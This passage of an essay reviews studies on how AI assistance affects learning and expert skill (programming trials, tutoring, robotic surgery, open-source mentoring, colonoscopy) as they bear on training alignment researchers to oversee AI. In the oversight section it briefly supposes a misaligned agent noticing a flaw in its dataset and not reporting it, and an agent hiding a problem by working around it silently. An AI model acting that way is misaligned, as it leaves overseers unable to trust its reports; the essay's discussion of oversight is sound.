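Whenever two or more lines of code, or at least 50 characters, were added to a file at once, the gate blocked the change and opened a window. It asked the participant to explain the code's causal logic and how it updated the application's state, meaning what the application remembers, such as which courses a student has chosen. A second model, GPT-4o, graded the answer from 1 to 5. An answer that only restated the code scored 1, and one that identified a single relevant part scored 2. To pass, participants needed a 3, which meant explaining how the parts worked together to produce the result. If they failed, GPT-4o asked two or three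 guiding questions without revealing the answer, and they tried again. They needed 2.4 attempts on average, and most rejected answers only repeated the prompt or the names in the code.

Both AI groups built much better applications than the hand-coders. The unrestricted group's applications scored 92% on average, the gated group's 89%, and the hand-coders' 65%. The unrestricted group took 48 minutes on average and the gated group took 65, while the hand-coders used nearly all of their 90 minutes.

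Sankaranarayanan then switched off the AI and broke everyone's application in the same way. The code no longer waited for the server to confirm an enrolment, or undid it if the server refused. A course would appear on the screen, then vanish when the user refreshed the page. Participants had 30 minutes to fix it. In the unrestricted group, 20 of 26 people failed (77%), compared with 10 of 26 in the gated group (38%) and 8 of 26 in the group that coded by hand (31%).

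Like the probe that scored 97%, the broken application produced a visible result that looked fine. Unrestricted users tended to search the code that drew the page, where nothing was wrong, and neglected the code that fetched the data.

The gate deserves less credit than these numbers suggest, however, because the test broke a state update, and the gate had repeatedly prompted participants to explain how their code handled state updates. Of the gated participants who fixed the fault, 64% said that the gate was the only reason they knew where to look. This is good evidence that explaining a mechanism helps people repair it. If the fault had been in the code that detects clashing timetables, the gate might have helped much less. Gated participants also spent 16 more minutes on the task, and Sankaranarayanan concedes that the interruption itself may have contributed. The comparison with hand-coders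 is weaker still, since they had finished less of the application and had less code to search.

A coding agent for research could do something similar. Before generating "a dataset of honest and concealing answers", it could ask the researcher to explain every way the two kinds of answer would differ. A beginner who had to write this down would have a decent chance of noticing that all the concealing answers were about painkillers. The explanations would be harder to grade, though. A model can easily recognise a correct explanation of a React application because thousands of people have written one, but there is no comparable stock of correct explanations for a new experiment.

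### When an agent edits the files

Shen and Tamkin, whose participants used a chat window, expected agents to harm learning more, since agents require even less of the user. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. Half used an agent that edited their files directly. The others used a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The experiment had no group without AI.

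Students who used the agent finished faster and more accurately. They then did much worse on twelve questions about their own code, such as what a given part was for (d above 0.80, p < 0.002). But when everyone had to add new features without the agent, those who had used it earlier did about as well as the others, or slightly better.

Balepur and colleagues explain this as two effects cancelling out. Agent users understood their code less, but they had better code to start from. Among students whose first versions were equally good, the agent users did worse. That comparison is less reliable than the main one because it adjusts for the quality of the first version, which the agent itself affected. The unadjusted result is fairly favorable to delegation, at least over a single afternoon, because students who delegated handed in better work and could extend it about as well, although they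 could not explain it.

The agent also hid differences between students. Among chatbot users, those who knew more about web programming at the start built better pages. Among agent users, nearly everyone's page was good, and those who knew more at the start did better only on the questions about the code. A mentor who sees only results would have the same problem with junior researchers who use agents, and would have to ask them why they ran an experiment the way they did.

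Reading an agent's code carefully seems to recover part of what people miss by not writing it. Agent users just copied out the task's requirements in 79% of their prompts. Seven of them at some point approved the agent's changes one file at a time, and they averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for the six who sometimes accepted changes without reviewing them. The careful reviewers also knew more to begin with, and even they did not reach the chatbot group's average. However, the students did not know that questions were coming, and a researcher who expects to defend an experiment to a mentor has more reason to read closely. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, which is now far behind the best models. Newer agents explain their work better but also produce more of it, so it is hard to guess whether the gap would be larger or smaller today.

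### Answers on demand

Researchers also need to keep going when something doesn't work. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested whether using AI affects this persistence, in three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. Participants worked through a series of problems, and some of the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the model the solutions, so participants could get one just by typing "answer?". Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to do alone. They could skip any problem, and the researchers took skipping as a sign of giving up because wrong answers carried no penalty.

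| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: after AI / no AI | Skipped: after AI / no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. This could remove weak participants from the group without AI but keep those who copied answers from the AI. The second experiment avoided this problem with a pretest. The difference in solved problems shrank to six percentage points, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. So the evidence that AI users solve fewer problems on their own afterwards is stronger than the evidence that they give up sooner. Payment also did not depend on correct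 answers, and people may be more persistent with a project they chose themselves.

In the second experiment, people who said they had mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. This seems to support the better patterns in Shen and Tamkin's table, but much of the difference could come from the kind of people who chose to ask for hints. People who had the AI and reported not using it solved 89%, well above the 77% in the group that never had it. Both groups had worked without help, so the assistant can hardly explain that difference. The people who chose not to use it were probably more able or more motivated, even though the groups had done about equally well on the short pretest.

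The largest of these trials took place in a Turkish secondary school in autumn 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand students one of two AI tutors or none while they practised mathematics (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025). The trial covered about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute sessions (Dolan, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, 2026). In each session, a teacher presented the material, the students practised, and then they took an exam without notes or computers.

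One tutor, GPT Base, behaved like ordinary ChatGPT. Its users scored 48% higher than the control group during practice and 17% lower in the exam. The other, GPT Tutor, had instructions from teachers to give hints instead of answers. Its users scored 127% higher during practice and about the same as the control group in the exam. The hints therefore prevented most of the harm, but the gains during practice did not raise exam scores.

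GPT Tutor also had the correct solutions, whereas GPT Base got the right answer only 51% of the time, and students copied its mistakes. Some of the harm may have come from these mathematical errors, which a current model would rarely make at this level. Errors probably don't explain all of the harm, because the GPT-5 assistant in Liu and colleagues' experiments had the right answers and people still did worse afterwards.

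Dolan also reports that GPT Base users felt they had learned as much as everyone else. A trial with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), found that people later did worse without AI than their performance with it had suggested. This matters for never-skilling because a beginner who has always worked with an agent can judge their ability only by that inflated performance.

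### Trials in which AI users learned more

Not every experiment found harm. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use ordinary AI tools. On a test without AI straight afterwards, this half scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 standard deviations) higher than the control group, and a week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. Cheating, which was more common in the AI group, explains some of the first gain, but the researchers estimate that it explains at most about a third.

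The results probably differ from those of the Trio experiment because the AI replaced different work. Students with AI spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching, and the test was about the topic. In the Trio experiment, people handed over the programming and then took a quiz on programming. People who delegate a task seem to miss what they would have learned by doing it, but they can learn something else if they use the freed time for it. This again raises the question of whether alignment researchers develop research taste more from debugging or from thinking about results.

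Contractor and Reyes also collected 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments. Combined with their own, these show an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations from AI, although many of the positive results came from AI that acted as a coach or from lessons that a teacher guided. For programming, they cite a 2023 experiment by Kazemitabaar and colleagues and put the benefit at 0.41 standard deviations on a code-modification test a week later, but Balepur and colleagues list the same experiment among those that found harm. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial by Fan and colleagues with 117 people, in which ChatGPT improved essays but made no detectable difference to what people learned.

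Few of these experiments test the argument that delegation speeds up learning, because that argument is about how much a beginner learns in a year, and most of the experiments measure how much people learn from one task. In Sankaranarayanan's experiment, the participants with unrestricted AI use finished with about 40 of their 90 minutes left, but they weren't asked to build a second application. Building one might have helped them catch up with the participants who coded by hand, or they might have failed to understand that one too. Contractor and Reyes kept learning time roughly equal, and theirs is the trial in which AI users did better. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the assistant saved only about two minutes, too little to make up for the AI users' lower scores.

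### What a quiz an hour later can show

Most of the trials tested people within minutes or hours of the task, and even a week's delay is long for this literature. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* mentions only one trial with a much longer delay. In that trial, Barcaui gave 120 people a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in traditional ways. None of the programming trials had a comparable follow-up. The difference in scores on the Trio quiz might disappear within a month if people kept using the library, or grow if delegating became a habit.

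The evidence for longer periods is only observational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records showed stronger signs of AI-style practice tended to improve more slowly, except among those on the rosters of two elite student competitions. Perhaps these stronger programmers used AI to practise more, while the others used it to avoid practising. Alternatively, people who were improving slowly for other reasons may have turned to AI.

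None of these trials measured research taste. The experimenters chose the problem, specified what a solution had to do and knew the right answer, so no participant had to decide whether the timer was worth building, or whether an odd result was a bug or a discovery. Debugging questions come closest, because people have to notice that something is wrong and think of a cause. But a broken program usually shows some sign that it is broken, and people taking the Trio quiz were told there was an error to find, whereas the painkiller researcher had to suspect one on Friday without any prompt.

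### Is a test without AI the right test?

In most of these experiments, the harm appeared only after the experimenters took the AI away, which rarely happens at work. Few people would judge programmers by how well they work without a compiler. Many of Sankaranarayanan's unrestricted users could probably have repaired their applications with an assistant switched on. One of Balepur and colleagues' students asked "What's the point of learning all this" when AI can build it for you. If AI will always be available, it makes sense to measure what a person and an AI system achieve together, and by that measure AI users did at least as well in every programming trial described here.

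Shen and Tamkin anticipated part of this objection. They left code-writing questions out of the quiz because anyone can correct a syntax error with a search or a question to an AI. They kept questions on debugging, code reading and concepts, which they consider necessary for supervising code that AI has written.

The best reason to care about what people can do without AI is that they need to oversee it. Overseers use AI but also have to judge its work, and a check is of little use if it fails for the same reason as the work it checks. For example, an agent might write a dataset in which every answer that conceals something is about painkillers. If it missed this pattern while writing the answers, it may miss it again when a researcher asks whether the dataset is fair. A misaligned agent may detect the pattern and not report it.

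The overseer can still use AI. A model from another company can check the first model's work, much as GPT-4o graded explanations of Claude's code in Sankaranarayanan's experiment. But the two models may miss the same errors, since they learn from similar data, and when they disagree somebody has to decide which is right. That person needs to think of running the probe on the original model, or at least recognise why it matters when an AI suggests it, though they may never need to write a fine-tuning script from memory.

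People can also miss an AI's mistakes while they are using it. Sankaranarayanan cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 management consultants. The AI made consultants faster and improved their work on tasks it could handle. On tasks beyond its abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct answer. A test without AI would have missed this effect. These consultants were highly skilled, but their skill did not stop them from trusting the AI when it was wrong, so learning a job by hand may be necessary for checking an AI's work but is not sufficient.

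A better experiment would randomly assign half of a group of junior researchers to code by hand for several months, and the other half to delegate the code and use the time they saved to complete more projects. It would then give everyone finished projects from an agent, some with a planted flaw like the painkiller topic, and let them check the work with any tools they liked, including AI. It would count the flaws they found and the sound results they wrongly rejected. If those who had delegated found as many flaws as those who had coded by hand, there would be much less reason to worry about delegation, even if they could not answer any questions about Trio.

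## Robotic surgery and open-source mentoring: when experts no longer need the apprentice

In the programming experiments, the researchers gave everyone a task. At work, beginners usually get tasks from someone more experienced, often because that person has too much to do. AI can therefore affect how much beginners learn, even if the beginners never use it, by changing how much experts need their help.

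### Learning by being useful

In *Situated Learning* (1991), the anthropologist Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger described how people learn a trade by helping with its work, a process they called legitimate peripheral participation. Newcomers' participation is legitimate because they have an accepted role in real work, unlike pupils doing exercises, and peripheral because they do only a small part of it. As they learn, they take on more of the work, until they are full members of the trade.

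Lave's main example in *Situating Learning in Communities of Practice* comes from Brigitte Jordan's fieldwork with Maya midwives in Yucatán. A girl whose mother or grandmother is a midwife runs errands, fetches supplies and overhears stories about difficult births. Years later she may give some clients a massage because the midwife is too busy. She takes over the routine and tedious parts of the work first. Hardly anyone sets out to teach her, and the midwife sees the arrangement mainly as some help to herself.

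The order of the tasks matters too. In the West African tailors' workshops that Lave studied, apprentices began by attaching buttons and hemming cuffs, then learned to sew the pieces together, and only later to cut the cloth, according to the extracts in Artyom's *Stories from "Situated Learning"*. This reversed the order of production and kept beginners away from the most serious mistakes. That is a point in favour of delegation, because a newcomer to alignment could likewise let an agent produce the painkiller experiment, start with Friday's question of what the 97% means, and learn to write Tuesday's script later. But the tailors' apprentices did eventually learn to cut, and some of them might never have learned if a machine had cut every garment.

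However, an apprentice can be useful to an expert without learning much. Lave and Wenger also describe apprentice butchers in American supermarkets, whose managers put them to work at the meat-wrapping machine. In some stores the machine was in a different room from the skilled butchers, so the apprentices could not watch them. An apprentice who wrapped meat well might do it for years. The managers needed this work, but it taught the apprentices almost nothing about cutting meat. Apprentices got more practice at cutting in poor neighbourhoods, where mistakes cost the store less. A junior researcher who spends a year restarting failed training runs could end up in the same position as the apprentices who wrapped meat.

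Lave and Wenger called their idea "an analytical viewpoint on learning" and denied that it was a teaching technique (quoted in New Learning Online's *Lave and Wenger on Situated Learning*). It doesn't predict how much a beginner loses when an expert stops needing help. Surgery offers a way to find out, because the same residents (trainee surgeons) learned one kind of operation that required their help and another that didn't.

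### When one surgeon could do the whole operation

In *Shadow Learning* (2018), the management researcher Matt Beane compared how residents learned traditional open surgery and robotic surgery. He observed operations at five hospitals over two years, then interviewed senior surgeons at 13 other leading teaching hospitals, along with residents those surgeons considered either high-performing or average. His later accounts differ on how many operations he watched. He gave a figure of 94 over 478 hours in one account, quoted in SurgRob's *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022), but mentioned hundreds in others.

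Open surgery usually takes four hands. *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (Beane, 2020) describes a resident, Kristen, who leads part of an open prostate operation while the senior surgeon works beside her and guides her. When he steps away, she closes the wound and lets a more junior resident put in the last stitches. The surgeon could not have done most of this alone, so teaching her took little extra effort.

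Six months later, Kristen takes part in the same operation with a robot. The surgeon sits at a console about 15 feet from the patient and controls all four of the robot's arms. Residents either stand at the bedside and suction smoke and fluid, or watch from a second console. Kristen will be lucky to operate for more than 15 minutes in four hours. Beane estimated in Robohub's *Beyond safety* (2015) that residents across his five hospitals generally spent a tenth to a twentieth as much time operating in robotic surgery as in open surgery.

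The robot's second console was meant to let surgeons hand control to residents, but Beane saw no notable increase in residents' operating time at hospitals that had one. Surgeons had good reasons to keep control. Beane watched one remove potentially cancerous lymph nodes in ten minutes, and on another day watched a resident struggle for forty minutes to do the same. Residents were presumably slow in open surgery too, but surgeons needed their help there.

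The practice residents did get was also worse. *Young doctors struggle to learn robotic surgery* (Beane, 2018) describes "helicopter" teaching, in which surgeons constantly criticised residents in front of the whole team and kept taking back control. In open surgery, a resident who made a mistake usually carried on working. One resident said that making a mistake at the console was like being sent to sit in the corner with a dunce cap. Yet every resident who finished the training could legally perform robotic surgery, even those who had hardly done any.

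Beane studied only one robot, Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci, and mostly urology. He did not randomly assign residents to hospitals with and without robots. Their training was also harder because they had to learn both open and robotic surgery in the time their predecessors had spent on one, and new rules had cut their working week from 120 hours to 80. But those rules applied to open surgery as well, so they can't explain why residents got so much less practice with the robot than in open surgery.

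Some hospitals seem to have adapted since. Ohio State Wexner Medical Center says its urology residents now take part in about 400 robotic operations over five years. It says the robot also records how they move the instruments, so teachers can assess them. The number of operations doesn't show how long each resident was in control. Still, the example suggests that surgeons can choose to train people whose help they don't need, if their hospital makes teaching part of the job.

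### How a minority learned anyway

Only a minority of the residents in Beane's study became competent with the robot. They did so by bending the rules of surgical training, mostly out of sight, which Beane calls shadow learning.

Many of them concentrated on robotic surgery while still at medical school and got less general training as a result. They became skilled with the robot, but most were heading for jobs that required general surgical skills, so they were less prepared for the rest of their work.

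Successful residents also rehearsed away from patients, although their profession valued learning on real ones. They spent long periods on simulators and watched recordings of operations on YouTube. Some made their own annotated recordings, which forced them to classify techniques, kinds of failure and responses to surprises. Their timetable rarely included time for the simulator, so they gave up sleep or time with their families to use it. Watching alone did not seem to be enough, a point a senior surgeon also made to Beane.

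The riskiest method for patients was for residents to operate near the limit of their ability, with little expert supervision, and learn from the struggle. Urology residents, whose departments had the most experience with robots, rotated into departments where the senior surgeons were less skilled with the robots. Those surgeons trusted the residents because of where they had trained, sometimes asked them for advice, and were less able to notice when the residents' work was poor.

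The other residents were also worse off, because senior surgeons gave more console time to residents who could already operate, which left less for those who were struggling. A small early advantage could therefore grow. Something similar could happen among junior alignment researchers if mentors give their time to whoever already produces good results, especially if an agent produced them.

### What Google Summer of Code mentors report

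Google Summer of Code is much closer to alignment research than robotic surgery is, since its newcomers work at a computer and can use AI. Since 2005, the programme has paired newcomers with mentors at more than 1,000 open-source organisations, which make software whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. Applicants often fix a few small problems in a project before they submit a proposal, and Google pays a stipend to those an organisation selects. Some later return as mentors.

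Xing, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Mentorship, Interrupted*, studied how AI has changed the programme. Three of the six authors work at Google, which runs it. The researchers screened every thread on the mentors' private mailing list from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to March 2026. They found 15 threads, with 194 replies, about AI and mentoring, all from the last year of that period. In June and July 2026 they interviewed 15 mentors and administrators, chosen from 132 people who had answered a questionnaire. The interviewees ranged from strong supporters of AI tools to strong opponents. The interview questions drew partly on Lave and Wenger's theory.

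Mentors said that applications now reveal much less about the applicant. One had received proposals that still contained the words "here is the proposal you asked for". Another selected someone because of a good proposal, then found that this person could not use Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. Small starter tasks used to show who was capable, but applicants can now complete them with AI. In response, some organisations ask applicants to write code during a video call, or prefer people who have already contributed for months.

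Reviewing contributors' code has become more work for mentors. One mentor described submissions of 5,000 lines from people who expected a review within two days. Another estimated that reviews took 20 to 30% longer when contributors disclosed using AI, because of the extra tests. Several said that enforcing rules now took up time they would rather have spent teaching. One organisation that had banned AI left the programme because it could not keep up.

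Mentors also trust contributors less. They used to assume that whoever submitted code had at least read it. One said that review went better when they could tell what the contributor had been thinking. Another asked contributors why they had made a change and got an AI-generated answer. This suggests that mentors may not be able to find out what a junior researcher understands just by asking, at least in writing.

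Surgical robots made experts more productive, so they no longer needed beginners' help. In open-source projects, AI let beginners produce more than mentors could check. In both cases, beginners' help became less valuable relative to the expert time it took up.

AI also saved mentors some work. It gave contributors instant feedback on their code, although one mentor found it caught syntax errors but missed mistakes about what the software was for. Another mentor used it to transcribe meetings and summarise submissions, and doubted that mentoring would have been manageable a few years earlier, without it. A third thought it helped newcomers ask more nuanced questions.

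Xing and colleagues think mentors matter more now because finished code no longer shows what its author understands, so a person has to find out. They therefore prefer rules about understanding to rules about authorship. Mentors find it almost impossible to prove that AI wrote something, but they can ask a contributor to explain a decision and how they checked it. If the contributor can't, the mentor has found something to teach. Today's contributors are also the programme's future mentors, so when a mentor gives up in frustration, the programme may lose future mentors as well as a summer's teaching.

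The researchers did not interview any newcomers, so the claim that contributors learn less is only the mentors' impression, and newcomers may see it differently. In *Verification-Conditioned Use*, Bastos and Ribeiro (2026) interviewed 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil, who said they mostly used AI where they could check the result. One used it only for things she already knew how to do. If most newcomers used AI this way, mentors would have little to complain about. But people are not reliable judges of their own habits, and Bastos and Ribeiro noticed that their interviewees tended to deny depending on AI.

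### A junior researcher or an agent

Suppose an alignment mentor wants to know whether the painkiller probe also flags answers from the original model, which has no secret. A few years ago, a mentor without time to run this control might have asked a junior researcher to do it. The mentor would have explained why the control mattered, and a day or two later they would have looked at the result together. The junior researcher would have learned what a control is for. Today the mentor can ask an agent to run it instead and have the result within a few hours.

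Agents still fail at many tasks, so the mentor may want someone to check the results, which could be a good new task for a beginner. Reading fifty examples from an agent's dataset is useful, carries little risk and is close to the judgment the beginner needs to learn. But a beginner who only confirms that the agent's code ran will learn little of that judgment, like the apprentice at the wrapping machine.

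No study seems to examine how alignment mentors choose between an agent and a junior researcher, but economists have worked out what could happen if juniors have only their labour to offer. Employers hesitate to pay for general training because a competitor can hire the person afterwards. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* explains that junior work has traditionally solved this problem. For example, a law firm bills clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts.

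*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models what happens to this bargain when AI can do the junior work. The outcome depends on the ratio of what a fully trained person produces with AI to what AI produces alone. If this ratio is above about 2.72 (the mathematical constant *e*), taking on an apprentice remains at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below that, the expert has less valuable knowledge left to sell and the training gets shorter, and further progress in AI may end the arrangement altogether. Nobody has measured the ratio for alignment research. It probably varies widely by task, and it could fall as agents improve.

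In a second model, from Ide's *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), novices can learn less even if they all keep their jobs. Each novice works beside an expert and ends up as skilled as that expert. Novices have no savings and can't borrow against skills that a lender could neither verify nor seize, so they work in exchange for training. When machines take over some of that work, the best experts need fewer novices, and some novices learn from less skilled experts instead. Output rises at once, but the best methods spread more slowly, and growth can slow later.

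But if automation reduces the time it takes to supervise each piece of work, the best experts may take on more novices in total, and their methods may spread faster. This is the economic version of the argument that delegation speeds up learning. Ide thinks early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better, though that evidence concerns employment and does not track who learned from whom. Mentors in Google Summer of Code reported that AI made supervision slower overall.

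Alignment mentors may also have better reasons to teach than getting cheap help. A mentor who wants more people working on AI safety loses nothing if a student later joins another organisation, and a charity can pay for training that an employer would not. Such mentors might not mind that an agent could have run the control faster. But they also used to learn from small tasks which students were ready for harder ones. The open-source mentors lost this information when AI began completing the starter tasks, however much they wanted to teach.

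Mentors can also give juniors work that could be done without them. Beane describes a study by Callen Anthony of an investment bank that used algorithms to help value companies. Junior analysts collected the data, and senior partners increasingly interpreted it without them. One group ignored this division and did the analysis together. This took longer, and the juniors introduced mistakes that were difficult to catch. But the group discovered that the bank's software packages sometimes gave values for the same company that differed by billions of dollars. They might have missed this if the juniors and partners had worked separately.

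### Experiments do not need patients

The comparison with surgery may not hold, because a junior researcher can practise alone. A resident cannot operate on a patient without a senior surgeon's permission, so residents lost most of their practice when surgeons stopped needing their help. A junior alignment researcher can download a small model, give it a secret and train a probe to find it. BlueDot Impact's *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* has newcomers do a whole research project in 30 hours, with agents writing the code.

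This removes many of the drawbacks of shadow learning. Surgical residents had to rehearse on simulators, which only imitate operations, but an experiment on a small model is a real experiment. A failed experiment usually wastes some time and computing power but doesn't injure anyone. Some research requires permission to use a laboratory's largest models or private tools, but a beginner can learn a great deal before needing them. Loss of access to practice is therefore a much smaller danger in alignment research than in robotic surgery.

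Open-source contributors are also free to practice as much as they want, but their mentors still worry about how much they learn. Anyone can download the code and spend a month debugging it, or ask AI to do the debugging. One newcomer told a mentor to expect no more submissions until the newcomer's AI limit renewed. Unlike surgical residents, who wanted more practice and could not get it, a newcomer with an agent may choose not to practice.

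Practising alone also works better for debugging than for interpreting results, since a researcher without a mentor may take the probe's 97% for a success and move on to the next project. A mentor who doesn't need a junior researcher's help could still find the problem in half an hour. But the Effective Altruism Forum post *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* points out that senior researchers with time to mentor are already scarce in AI safety. The junior researcher also has to bring the result to the mentor, and some Anthropic staff say junior colleagues now bring them fewer questions.

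## Endoscopists and pilots: what happens to the skill of those who monitor

The surgeons who no longer needed residents kept operating, so they stayed skilled. When a machine takes over the work, experts lose practice too. Their job becomes watching the machine and stepping in when it fails, which is much of what overseeing AI research would involve.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is harder than it sounds, using examples mainly from industrial plants and some from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate a plant because they think human operators are slow and unreliable. They automate whatever they can specify and leave the rest to the operators, usually monitoring the system and taking over when something goes wrong.

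Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to keep correcting. After a long period of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one. This loss matters because people take over when the plant is behaving strangely, and controlling it then requires more skill than usual.

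Operators also need to know how the plant works to find out what is wrong. Bainbridge thought people develop this knowledge only by using it and seeing the results, and that they understand and remember little of what they are taught in a classroom without practice. She noted a concern that automated systems were "riding on" the skills of monitors who had once run the process by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. Four decades later, the same concern applies to junior alignment researchers.

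Monitoring is hard in itself. Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also compensate for a growing fault, so that operators don't see it until it is too late. A coding agent may hide a problem in the same way if it works around a strange result without reporting it.

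The last step of Bainbridge's argument is the most relevant to AI. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, it makes little sense to ask a person to check those decisions. Bainbridge called such checking "an impossible task". At most, the person can judge whether the decisions look acceptable.

Some of these problems depend on time pressure, which matters less in research. A plant operator may have only a few minutes to act, but a researcher can spend a day on the painkiller probe, rerun it and ask a colleague. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. But the extra time only helps if the researcher has some idea of what might be wrong with the 97%.

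### Four Polish clinics

The best-known measurement of this effect with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The endoscopist looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of an endoscopist's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. AI systems can now mark possible growths in the video.

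*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. The centres were in a trial that switched the AI on for some days and off for others, so the endoscopists still did many examinations without it. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

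Nineteen endoscopists carried out these 1,443 examinations. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 examinations done before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of the 648 done afterwards, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This before-and-after comparison had no control group of endoscopists who never got the AI, so anything else that changed that winter could also explain the fall. Workload, for example, rose. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*,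 Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said that busier or more tired doctors might find fewer adenomas. He also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead.

The patients also differed between the two periods. Those in the second were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. However, the adjustment used only two age groups, under 60 and 60 or older, and the researchers did not know why more than a third of the patients had been referred.

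On days with AI, the same endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. This was higher than on days without it but lower than the 28.4% from before they had any AI, although the latter difference could be chance. Perhaps the patients in the second period had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that AI helps less than randomised trials imply, because those trials compare it with endoscopists whose unaided work has already got worse.

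The fall was also uneven. The five female endoscopists' detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Rates fell most at the two centres that started highest. Some of this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, though these were rare.

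If AI did cause the fall, the endoscopists may have become less attentive without forgetting anything. Budzyń and colleagues assume that people who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they have to decide without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while using AI. Romańczyk told Michigan Public (2025) that doctors had learned from books and teachers, but "no one told us how to use AI".

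van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, interpreted the result more favourably. They call it "skill reallocation". An endoscopist who trusts the AI to spot growths might pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each growth. They think this is safe only if hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI fails, for example by scheduling regular work with it switched off. In a reply printed beside the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

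### A Norwegian trial with a different result

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) reported a larger test. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

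| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 experienced (Budzyń and colleagues) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| 6 experienced (Pedersen and colleagues) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced (Pedersen and colleagues) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish figures count examinations with at least one adenoma, while the Norwegian ones count those with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so only the changes within each row are comparable. AI helped the less experienced Norwegian endoscopists while they had it. Once it was gone, neither Norwegian group was significantly better or worse than at the start. The less experienced group's apparent improvement to 36.3% almost disappears after adjustment for differences between patients.

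Pedersen and colleagues think the two studies may both be right. When researchers measured the endoscopists' unaided work, those in Poland were still using AI on other days, while those in Norway had stopped using it altogether. The Polish endoscopists may have come to expect help, and might have recovered once they knew they would not get any. That would be a problem of attention, which is much less serious than losing the ability to recognise an adenoma.

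The Norwegian trial has weaknesses too. Its experienced endoscopists gained nothing from the AI even while they were using it, and Pedersen and colleagues suspect that some disliked it. If they ignored it, they had little reason to lose skill because of it. Three of the seven less experienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. That group's last phase came, on average, well over a year after its first, so ordinary learning could have hidden some harm.

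A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed endoscopists at a single centre for three years and found no decline in their performance when they worked without AI. Those who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) finds this reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system.

The evidence that AI makes experienced endoscopists lose their skill is fairly weak. The Polish study may show that endoscopists do worse without AI while they are used to having it, but the evidence that this effect lasts is even weaker. But this is only mildly reassuring about coding agents. An endoscopist with AI still steers the camera, searches the bowel wall and decides what to remove, whereas a researcher who delegates the painkiller experiment may do none of Tuesday's work.

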